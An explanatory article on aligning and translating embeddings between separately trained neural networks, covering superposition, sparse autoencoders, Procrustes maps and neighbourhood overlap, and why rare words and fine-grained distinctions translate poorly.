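# Loss of rare and fine-grained concepts when translating between neural networks

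## How one network's representations are translated into another's

A neural network turns every input, whether a word, a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers called representations, or embeddings. Two networks that learned from similar data produce different lists for the same input, but researchers can often convert one network's lists into the other's, or match the properties that the two networks encode. Translation can mean either procedure. It tends to work well for common and broad concepts, and less well for concepts that are rare in the data and, in some settings, for fine distinctions between similar things. One explanation is that each network encodes its rare concepts in its own way. The competing explanation is that the networks share these concepts, but researchers lack the data, capacity or measurements to match them.

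### Representations, features and superposition

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector, an ordered list of n numbers, to each input. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow in n-dimensional space. Training tends to give related things vectors that point in similar directions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat" and "kitten", which lie close together, and "truck", which lies farther away. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

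A toy network with two dimensions might place cat at (4, 3), kitten at (3, 4) and truck at (3, −4). All three vectors have length 5. The dot product of cat and kitten is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine similarity of cat and truck is 0.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the representation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the classic evidence, which is arithmetic on word vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". A representation h is then a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the input has it. The representation of a French sentence about a dog includes some of the French direction and some of the dog direction. The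 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses exceptions, such as representations of weekdays and months that lie on circles, which no single direction captures.

There are far more properties worth encoding than a network has dimensions, and a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Networks can encode more than n properties by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, reading along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU that many networks already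 use, leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were present.

Superposition, or storing more features than there are dimensions, is most useful when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, with some interference. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, which affects how one should test for them. In the smallest case, described by Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, a readout with a ReLU recovers about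 99% of the variation in each. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A poor score on a linear test is thus weak evidence that a concept is missing.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to undo the overlap. In the version used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an encoder multiplies the representation by a learned matrix, adds an offset and sets negatives to zero. This produces a long list of activations, nearly all zero. A decoder then multiplies each activation by its own learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. The learned directions form the dictionary.

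Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of them responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and no single neuron detects Arabic script as this feature does. Results like this made sparse autoencoders popular, though Shi and colleagues caution that a wide dictionary only supplies candidate directions, which may not be the features the network itself uses.

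### Why the coordinates do not line up

Rotating the toy network's plane by 90 degrees sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). Cat moves to (−3, 4), kitten to (−4, 3), and truck to (4, 3), where cat was before.

| Word | First network | Second network (turned by 90°) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| kitten | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| truck | (3, −4) | (4, 3) |

Concepts within the second network still have the same similarities to each other, 0.96 for cat and kitten and 0 for cat and truck. But the first network's cat has a similarity of 0 to the second network's cat and matches the second network's truck perfectly. Anyone who compared the two networks number by number would therefore translate "cat" as "truck".

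Training does not favor any one of these layouts. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss functions of most embedding models depend only on distances or dot products, which stay the same when all the embeddings are rotated or reflected together. The random starting values determine the orientation. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about word embeddings inside a larger network. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the embedding and undoing it in the next set of weights gives the same model with different coordinates. Layers that apply an operation such as ReLU to each number separately have less freedom because the individual numbers, the neurons, have a special status, though their order is still arbitrary.

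Real models behave much like the toy. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between two models' raw vectors for the same text. For most pairs of models, it was between −0.03 and 0.04. The exceptions were pairs among three models built on the language model BERT, which had similarities of 0.38 to 0.68, presumably because the models inherited part of their coordinates from BERT.

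### Matching neurons and features one by one

The most literal form of translation matches individual neurons or features in one network with those in the other. Researchers feed the same inputs to both networks, record how strongly each neuron or feature responds to each input, and correlate the responses. Correlation depends only on when and how strongly two units respond, so the networks don't need to share a coordinate system. Cosine similarity between feature directions is simpler, but it makes sense only when both directions are in the same space, as when researchers train two dictionaries on one network.

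In an early study, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) paired neurons across four copies of one image classifier. The copies differed only in their random starting values, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers used two pairing methods. A best match gives each neuron its most correlated partner, even if another neuron already has that partner. A one-to-one assignment uses each partner once and maximizes the sum of the correlations.

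Best matching and one-to-one assignment can give different results. Suppose neuron A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and at 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.85 with B1 and at 0.2 with B2. Best matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because the other pairing would total only 1.1. Li and colleagues point out that if one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one assignment must pair the sixth with a nearly unrelated neuron. The low score of that pair then reflects the different number of neurons, and both networks may still represent faces equally well.

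In the first layer, their best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, while some "rare" features appear in one network but not another. "Rare" here means that few networks learn the feature, not that the feature is uncommon in the data.

Matching individual neurons can also miss features that both networks represent. If two features that each align with one neuron are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although no information has been lost, as Shi and colleagues note. A search for matching neurons would then find only poor matches. Features from a sparse autoencoder should match better, and they did when Bricken and colleagues compared two language models that differed only in their random seed. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The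 Arabic-script feature had a match with a correlation of 0.91, so a rare concept can still match well. But this is one favourable case, because Bricken and colleagues chose the feature for being easy to analyse, and a script with its own characters is among the easiest things to distinguish in text.

### Learning a map between whole spaces

The second approach learns a function that maps any vector from one network's space into the other's, rather than working with individual parts. Most methods learn it from anchor pairs, which are the two networks' encodings of the same inputs. The first network's anchor vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and the second network's corresponding vectors form the columns of Y. If the map may only rotate or reflect, the task is to find the matrix Q that minimises the total squared distance between QX and Y, subject to QᵀQ = I, which preserves all lengths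 and angles. This orthogonal Procrustes problem has an exact solution, Q = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, a standard factorisation in which U and V are themselves rotations or reflections.

In the toy example, cat and kitten can serve as anchors. The recipe then recovers the 90-degree turn, and applying it to truck, which was not used in the fitting, gives the correct answer, (4, 3). With cat as the only anchor, a rotation and a reflection both fit, so truck could land at (4, 3) or at the opposite point, (−4, −3). More dimensions require more anchors. Most of the models that Jha and colleagues tested use 768 numbers per text, so determining every direction takes 768 independent anchor pairs, even with noiseless data. A concept whose direction barely appears among the anchors may end up in the wrong place even though both networks encode it in corresponding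 ways.

Maystre and colleagues proved a bound on how closely a rotation can align two spaces. If the dot products in the two spaces differ by no more than δ (as a root mean square over all pairs of items), the best rotation brings corresponding vectors to within an average squared distance of √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.39, compared with a squared distance of 2 between two vectors of length 1 at right angles. Because the bound covers only the average, it doesn't guarantee that rare concepts are translated well. An average squared distance of 0.01 could mean that 99.5% of the items are translated perfectly and the other 0.5% end up at right angles to their correct vectors.

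Dropping the condition on Q gives a free linear map, which can also stretch and skew. It always fits the anchors at least as well as a rotation does, but it may distort distances between other items. Maystre and colleagues compared the two on film embeddings retrained on successive months of ratings, and the rotation did better both at finding similar films and at predicting genres. When anchors are few, ridge regression offers a compromise that allows any linear map but penalises large entries. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with the other two.

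Another test of a map is whether the second network can use its output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) used a linear map to feed one image classifier's activations into the upper layers of another that differed only in its starting values. When the map was trained on the classification task itself, the combined network came close to the original accuracy at most layers of a standard model, ResNet-20, and kept 80% of it at the worst layer. When the map was instead fitted by least squares, only to bring its output close to the second network's activations, accuracy was fairly good at many layers but collapsed at several others. A small distance between vectors therefore does not guarantee that the map preserves the details the second network relies on.

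Maps can also be nonlinear and learned without anchor pairs. For example, Jha and colleagues' vec2vec learns to translate between text-embedding models from unpaired vectors.

### Comparing neighbourhoods without a map

The third approach does not translate anything. It checks whether the same items lie near each other in both spaces, which no rotation can affect. For each item i, let A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first network and B(i) the same set in the second. The neighbourhood overlap, or mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, that Huh and colleagues use is

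overlap(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

the number of shared neighbours divided by k, averaged over all items.

With k = 3, suppose the nearest neighbours of "cat" are kitten, dog and lion in one network and dog, kitten and rabbit in the other. The lists share two of three words, so the overlap is 2/3, regardless of order. If the nearest neighbours of "truck" are van, bus and car in one network and van, tractor and train in the other, its overlap is 1/3. The average over the two words is 1/2.

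Real scores can be much lower. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with k = 10, and the overlap reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. This is still far above chance. Random neighbours would match about 1% of the time (10 out of 1,023), or slightly more here because the comparison used the best-scoring layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

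### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The optimistic reading of such results is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues attribute this convergence to larger models, more data and more varied tasks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since narrowed the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods.

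Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks cannot come to represent the same information if only one of them receives it. For example, it is hard to see what photograph would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". This limit matters less for networks that learned from similar data, and if the hypothesis is right, translation between them should eventually work for everything both have learned. Most of the evidence so far consists of averages and medians, which can look good because a few very common concepts translate well even when many rare ones fail, so they don't show which concepts survive translation.

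## What it means for a concept to be rare, fine-grained or lost

Researchers who report that "rare" or "subtle" concepts translate badly can mean that the concepts occur on few inputs, that they separate very similar things, or that they account for little of the variation among a network's vectors. These properties often go together, but each can occur without the others. "Lost" is also ambiguous, because a low score can mean either that the second network lacks the concept or that the measurement was poor.

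### Frequency, granularity and share of variance

A concept's frequency is the share of inputs, or of token positions in text, where it is present. Its granularity depends on what it is contrasted with. Telling a bird from a lorry is a coarse distinction, while telling a willow warbler from a chiffchaff, two small greenish birds of the same genus, is a fine one. Neither property depends on the network, because frequency describes the data and granularity describes a system of categories.

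Share of variance does depend on the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define it through a regression. They subtract the average representation from every vector, predict the vectors as well as possible from the value of one feature, and calculate what fraction of the total variance the prediction explains. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, is independent of all others, and adds a vector of length s whenever it is present. Its contribution to the total variance is then

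p(1 − p)s²,

where p is its frequency. With s = 1, this is 0.25 for a feature present on half of the inputs, 0.09 at a frequency of 10%, and about 0.0013 at 0.13%, the frequency of Arabic script in the one-layer language model's training data. To carry as much variance as the feature present half of the time, an Arabic-script feature would need a vector about 14 times as long.

Rare features therefore tend to have a small share of the variance, but common ones can too. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to answer two questions. The easy one asked for the value of a single input, and the hard one asked whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both features were present about half of the time, and the networks answered both questions perfectly on new data. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports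 that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in such a network and the hard feature around 5%. A plot of the top two principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, shows two clusters that differ only in the easy feature. But the network also relies on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the vectors along the hard feature's direction, the answers to the hard question flipped and the answers to the easy one stayed the same.

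Lampinen and colleagues also compared equally difficult features that were present on 50% and on 10% of the inputs. The rarer features explained less variance, although the networks again computed them with perfect accuracy. They suggest that networks learn frequent features earlier and so represent them more strongly. But the formula gives 0.25 for the 50% feature and 0.09 for the 10% feature even when their vectors have the same length, so a smaller share of the variance does not by itself show that a network encodes a rare feature more weakly.

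The share of variance a concept accounts for also differs between kinds of network. In image classifiers that learned to report colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. A concept can thus be prominent in one network and faint in another, even though both have learned it.

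Variance also doesn't measure how useful a direction is. Csiszárik and colleagues connected two image classifiers through maps limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained on the classification task did better than maps fitted to reproduce as much variance as possible, so some low-variance directions evidently mattered more to the task than higher-variance ones.

### Three cases

Text in an unusual script is rare but easy to distinguish. Arabic script is one example, and two separately trained language models had closely matching features for it. The main risk in translating such a concept is having too few examples to locate it.

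Distinctions between word senses can be fine without being rare. The everyday word "club" can mean a social or sporting group, or an organisation's decision-making body. In an example from *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified two such uses as different in meaning, while the human label treated them as the same because both refer to an organised group. Across six open models, the best average accuracy on this kind of question was 84.9% for coarse senses and 71.9% for fine ones. Granularity may not explain the whole gap, since the coarse test used 20 words and the fine test 924. Human reviewers also found that many of the apparent errors came from ambiguous labels or from differences between models and annotators in where one sense ends and another begins.

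Stronger models do much better, and Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that the leading ones pick the right sense from a dictionary's list about 95% of the time. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the senses themselves. On items that a panel of models had flagged as hard or suspicious, agreement among three professional lexicographers was only 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging fine senses into coarser ones raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy with each of the four coarse inventories tested. There is little reason to expect two networks to agree on a distinction that experts cannot reproduce. These tests measure the models' answers, not their vectors, so they show that current models can draw most of the distinctions, but not that two models represent them in corresponding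 ways.

Two species of one genus are usually both rare in general-purpose data and hard to tell apart. Suppose the second network's vector is (1, 0.1) for a willow warbler and (1, −0.1) for a chiffchaff, where the first number encodes everything the two birds have in common. A map that sends both birds to (1, 0) erases the difference between them, but its output still has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each correct vector. A high average similarity is therefore no evidence that fine distinctions survive. This would be true even if warblers were the most common thing in the data. Rarity adds a separate problem, because few anchor pairs will include either bird.

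### Five ways a concept can fail to come across

The target network may lack the concept. In the clearest case, inputs that differ only in this concept get identical vectors in the target network, so a map has no distinction to reproduce. More generally, no readout trained on plenty of labelled examples detects the concept better than chance, the network's behaviour doesn't depend on it, and adding anchor pairs doesn't improve its translation. The readouts should include nonlinear ones, since a linear readout can fail on features stored in superposition.

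Both networks may have the concept but divide it into different features. One form of this is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose one dictionary has a "dog" feature and a "dachshund" feature with perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a dachshund activates both at strength 1. A second dictionary can reconstruct the same vector with a single "dachshund" feature that points halfway between the two directions, while its "dog" feature does not activate. The total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features nested like this, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while the reconstruction stays perfect, so training favours it.

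The two "dachshund" directions now have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although neither dictionary has lost anything. When this failure occurs in data, the features match poorly one to one, but the concept can be read out well from both networks, and a combination of several features from one side predicts the feature on the other side well. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) produced a related effect by training sparse autoencoders with room for 160 features on artificial data that contained 80 known ones. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several learned directions could serve equally well for one true feature.

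A third possibility is that one or both networks learned the concept noisily. If a word occurs only a handful of times in training, its vector may depend partly on randomness in the training run. If each network's vector is the sum of a shared part and an independent random part of equal variance, the two vectors have a correlation of 0.5 even after perfect alignment. Averaging four aligned training runs for each network cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If the two kinds of network consistently encoded the word in different ways, averaging would not remove that disagreement.

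Retrained copies of one network can differ for reasons other than noise, so treating their agreement as a "noise ceiling", and everything above it as noise, can be a mistake. In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only on hard tasks resembled other networks trained on exactly the same tasks less than they resembled networks trained on easier ones, even though all of them solved their tasks reliably. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", with different intermediate results. When copies agree poorly but each handles a concept accurately, this suggests that they divide the concept up differently, because noise in the representation should also make the concept harder to read within each copy.

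Both networks may instead encode the concept well, but the map was fitted on too few examples of it. If a concept occurs on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 anchor pairs has about a 61% chance of containing no example. In that case, the error on the concept falls as researchers add anchors that contain it, although neither network has changed. The error is also larger on new examples than on the anchors. A penalty on large entries in the map can increase the error by shrinking rare directions.

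Finally, the translation may preserve the concept even when the similarity score is low. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one space with those in the other. It equals 1 when the spaces are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. Csiszárik and colleagues connected a trained image classifier to itself through a linear map, then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, their successful maps between separately trained ResNets averaged a CKA of 0.92.

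Small features are especially easy to miss in this way. Representational similarity analysis tests for a feature by correlating the full table of similarities between items with the table one would expect if only that feature mattered. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which this test had little power to detect dimensions with a small share of the variance. The paper's method, which first splits the table into separate dimensions, remained sensitive to the small ones, so the similarities did contain the information. A low score is therefore misleading when the second network can use the translated vectors to make the distinction.

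### How averages hide loss

A map can also score well while losing many features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features of equal strength whose frequency falls as 1/rank. The most common is present on 1% of inputs, the second on 0.5%, and the last on 0.001%. A feature present on a fraction p of inputs has variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is almost equal to p at such low frequencies, so each feature's variance is roughly proportional to its frequency. Now suppose a map translates the 500 most common features perfectly and drops the other 500.

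| Features by frequency rank | Share of variance if frequency falls as 1/rank | Share of variance if frequency falls as 1/rank² | Translated by the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 39.1% | 94.3% | all |
| 11–100 | 30.2% | 5.2% | all |
| 101–500 | 21.4% | 0.5% | all |
| 501–1,000 | 9.3% | 0.06% | none |

If concept frequency falls as 1/rank, the map keeps about 91% of the variance after losing the rarest half of the concepts. If frequency falls as 1/rank², it keeps about 99.9%. An average that counts every concept equally would be 50% in both cases. In the 1/rank case, losing only the most common concept would remove 13.4% of the variance, more than losing the 500 rarest together. A researcher who chose between those two maps by explained variance would therefore prefer the one that lost 500 concepts.

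CKA is even less sensitive to the tail, because it effectively weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the 1/rank case, if the 1,000 directions are perpendicular, removing the 500 rarest features lowers CKA with the original vectors from 1 to about 0.9997. By contrast, *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives an example with a few large components and many small ones, where removing only the largest component lowers CKA from 1 to 0.27.

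The same insensitivity appears in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting values. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the accuracy of a linear readout of whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the error left after the best rotation, passed the threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and found that CKA passed the threshold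 only after 99% of the components were deleted.

An average over all features also barely reflects a frequency band that contains few of them. Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting values on one language model, Pythia-160M, and matched their features. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8, but it ranged from 0.51 in the rarest band to 0.96 in the most common. The rarest band held only 127 of about 16,000 features, so the overall average would have dropped by only 0.004 if their similarity had been zero.

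Fine distinctions need their own test, even when the concepts are common. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that autoencoders designed to improve the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features did not necessarily separate the senses of ambiguous words better.

Researchers should therefore report translation results by frequency band, as Song and colleagues urge for feature matching, and by granularity within each band. For the warblers, the coarse test is whether the translated willow warbler lies closer to the second network's willow warbler than to its lorry. The fine test is whether it lies closer to the willow warbler than to the chiffchaff, and it requires a comparison set that includes similar birds. Running both tests on common and rare concepts would distinguish a map that fails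 on rare concepts from one that blurs fine distinctions among common and rare concepts alike.

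## Rare words: agreement between models falls with word frequency

Words are the easiest concepts to sort by frequency, because researchers can count them in a large body of text. The oldest experiments on translating between separately trained networks also used words, and grew out of attempts to build bilingual dictionaries automatically.

### Dictionaries from aligned word vectors

Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever introduced the method in 2013. To translate from Catalan to Portuguese, a researcher trains one set of word vectors on Catalan text and another on Portuguese text, then fits a linear map between the two spaces, using the entries of a small seed dictionary as anchor pairs. The researcher then maps each Catalan test word into the Portuguese space and takes the nearest Portuguese word as its translation. This task is called bilingual lexicon induction, and accuracy is the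 share of test words whose translation matches a reference dictionary.

In early work, rare words could lower translation accuracy. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues, 2018) uses a method that alternates between pairing the words of two languages one to one, given the current map, and refitting the map as a rotation on those pairs. For English and Hindi, accuracy was 10.5% when the method could pair any of 200,000 words in each language, and 31.8% when it could pair only the 40,000 most common. The restriction made little difference for English and German, whose shared script gave the method a better start.

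Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, measured the effect of word frequency. They built 40 dictionaries for pairs of Slavic and pairs of Romance languages, listing most of the inflected forms of each word, and applied the method of Ruder and colleagues to word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They fitted the map using only words from the 200,000 most common, but also tested it on much rarer words. From Catalan to Portuguese, accuracy was 83% for the 10,000 most common words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. Accuracy fell just as steeply for the other language pairs. Earlier tests mostly did not reveal this drop because the standard MUSE dictionaries consist largely of words from the top 10,000. In the 12 MUSE dictionaries that Czarnowska and colleagues examined, about 20% of the test words were also inflections of a word in the training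 set.

Rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency. Many are unusual forms of common verbs, and some forms are hard to translate for reasons other than rarity. Translation accuracy from French to Spanish was 57% for singular nouns, 35% for third-person plural futures ("they will speak") and 1.5% for plural imperatives ("speak!"). Yet the imperatives are more common than the futures, with 23% of them among the 100,000 most common words, compared with 12% of the futures. Czarnowska and colleagues suspect that ambiguity makes the imperatives harder. The French "parlez" can be an order or a statement ("you speak"), so its single vector has to cover both meanings, while Spanish has a separate word for each.

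Some of the loss also came from the map. When Czarnowska and colleagues restricted the method to pairing words of the same grammatical category during fitting, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.2% for French–Spanish and from 62.8% to 64.2% for Catalan–Portuguese, with the word vectors unchanged. These gains are small, and the restriction lowered accuracy for some Slavic pairs. Most of the drop could still come from poor vectors, since a network can learn little about a word that appears a few dozen times in Wikipedia.

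Reference dictionaries also omit valid translations. Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang (2021), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment*, checked 20 Chinese–English translations that a linear map had produced and that did not match the dictionary. Eleven were acceptable, including "penknife" for a word that means a small knife. If dictionaries omit a larger share of valid translations for rare words than for common ones, the measured drop in agreement is larger than the real one, but the sample was too small to break down by frequency.

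Other tests found no drop at all. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Static Word Embeddings and Contextual Representations for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, report the accuracy of a standard linear map for three frequency groups:

| Direction | High frequency | Middle frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 67.9% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| German to English | 76.1% | 71.8% | 76.1% |
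| English to French | 78.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| French to English | 79.7% | 80.9% | 82.9% |

The low-frequency words do slightly better than the high-frequency ones in three directions and equally well in the fourth. But Zhang and colleagues took the correct answers from MUSE, whose dictionaries favour common words, so the "low-frequency" words are probably much more common than a word at rank 200,000. Common words also tend to have more senses, which may make them harder to translate and hide a mild effect of rarity.

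Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang also found better results on average for low-frequency source words. Their method uses a large multilingual network to find matching sentences in two languages and align the words inside them. It outperformed a linear map by a larger margin on less frequent words, so information that the map failed to carry over was available to a network that was trained on more text and processed each word in context.

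### Retraining on the same text

Some disagreement between the word vectors of two languages reflects real differences in meaning, because no two languages divide up meanings in exactly the same way. Retraining one model on the same text removes this source of disagreement. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained the word-vector model word2vec ten times on the Penn Treebank, a small English corpus, changing only the random starting values. They then measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same between runs. Overlap was low for rare words and high for common ones, but in the middle of the range it varied greatly between words of similar frequency. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times often had quite different neighbours from one run to the next.

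Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,521 words across several corpora and algorithms to find out what else mattered. It accounted for 30% of the variation in overlap. The largest weights went to how early a word first appears in the training text, and raw frequency was not among the 28 largest. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) cites earlier work as finding that frequency is not a major factor, but points out that most of the other factors are tied to it. For example, a common word nearly always appears early in the text. The weights are also hard to compare because raw frequency is a count that can run into the thousands, so even an important effect would have a small weight per occurrence. The regression also left out most rare words, since it used only words found in all seven corpora.

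These experiments show that part of a rare word's vector can result from chance in the training run. But they used small models and small corpora, and modern language models are trained on millions of times more text.

### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, looked for the effect in modern models and proposed a statistical account of it. They write a network's representation of an input X as

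f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η(X).

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes X has. M(X) lists the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one attribute. The first term is the sum of the directions of the attributes X has, each scaled by its strength, and η(X) is an error vector added to that sum.

Z is the signal, which depends only on the input. For example, a bridge and a tunnel are both transport infrastructure, whichever network encodes them. M and A are the bias, which varies with a network's architecture, data and training objective. The error η is the noise, and its size depends on how well the network has learned X.

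The dot product of two representations splits along the same lines. One part counts the attributes that the two inputs share, weighted by strength. A second part comes from the overlap between the directions of different attributes. The rest is noise:

f(X₁)·η₁₂ + f(X₂)·η₁₁ − η₁₁·η₁₂,

where η₁₁ and η₁₂ are the errors on the two inputs in this network. Because all representations have length 1, errors of length at most ε can change the dot product by at most 3ε. With ε = 0.05 that is 0.15, enough to swap two neighbours whose similarities would otherwise be 0.6 and 0.5. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when bias and noise are both small, inputs that share enough attributes are neighbours in every network. As the noise grows, each network increasingly has neighbours of its own.

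The researchers tested the signal and the bias separately. Features from sparse autoencoders usually agreed better across models than the raw vectors did, but the researchers had first discarded features active on less than 0.001% of inputs as probable noise. Subtracting each model's average vector, which removes one simple kind of bias, raised agreement for nearly all pairs of models.

### The square-root law

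The noise part of the model implies that rarer words have larger errors in their vectors. Suppose a network's vector for a word is an average over the word's n occurrences in training, each of which contributes an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The errors partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/n and a typical size of σ/√n. Since n is proportional to the word's frequency f, the error is proportional to 1/√f.

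A word that is 100 times rarer therefore has √100 = 10 times the error. With a million occurrences the error is σ/1,000, and with 10,000 occurrences it is σ/100.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues divided a ranked list of the most frequent English words into overlapping windows of 500, starting a new window every 250 words (ranks 1 to 500, 251 to 750, and so on). In each window, they computed the neighbourhood overlap between models, using ten neighbours. The main comparison covered all 36 pairings of six language models with six text-embedding models. Overlap was consistently higher in windows of more frequent words, and it fell almost linearly as 1/√f increased, where f is the mean word frequency in the window.

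The trend was weaker between two language models or two text-embedding models, but still strong when measured by ten-neighbour overlap. In those comparisons, Bangachev and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same family. Such models learn from similar data and can make the same errors, which would look like agreement.

The trend persisted when the researchers controlled for two other possible explanations. First, language models tend to split rarer words into several tokens, and the experiment averaged those tokens' vectors, which could blur them. The researchers therefore tested only words that are a single token in every model. Second, the most common words include many grammatical ones, such as "the" and "of", so the researchers compared only words of one part of speech, such as nouns.

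And because neighbourhood overlap involves no map, a shortage of anchor pairs cannot explain the fall.

### How far the trend reaches

The words in this experiment are not very rare. Bangachev and colleagues plot frequencies from about 1 word in 600 to about 1 in 22,500. By a common rule of thumb, the word of rank r makes up about 0.1/r of English text, so the rarest words plotted would rank somewhere near 2,000. The Catalan words with 40% accuracy were about 100 times further down their list.

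The straight line cannot continue that far. The plotted overlaps lie roughly between 0.10 and 0.35. If, for example, a pair of models had an overlap of 0.30 where 1/√f is 25 and 0.20 where it is 150, a straight line through those points would reach the chance level of 2% (10 neighbours out of 499) at a word frequency of about 1 in 140,000. The line must bend before then, but the fit does not show whether it levels off near chance or well above it.

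For a word with unlimited data, 1/√f is zero, and the same illustrative line gives an overlap of only 0.32. If the model is right, most of the disagreement about common words is bias, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

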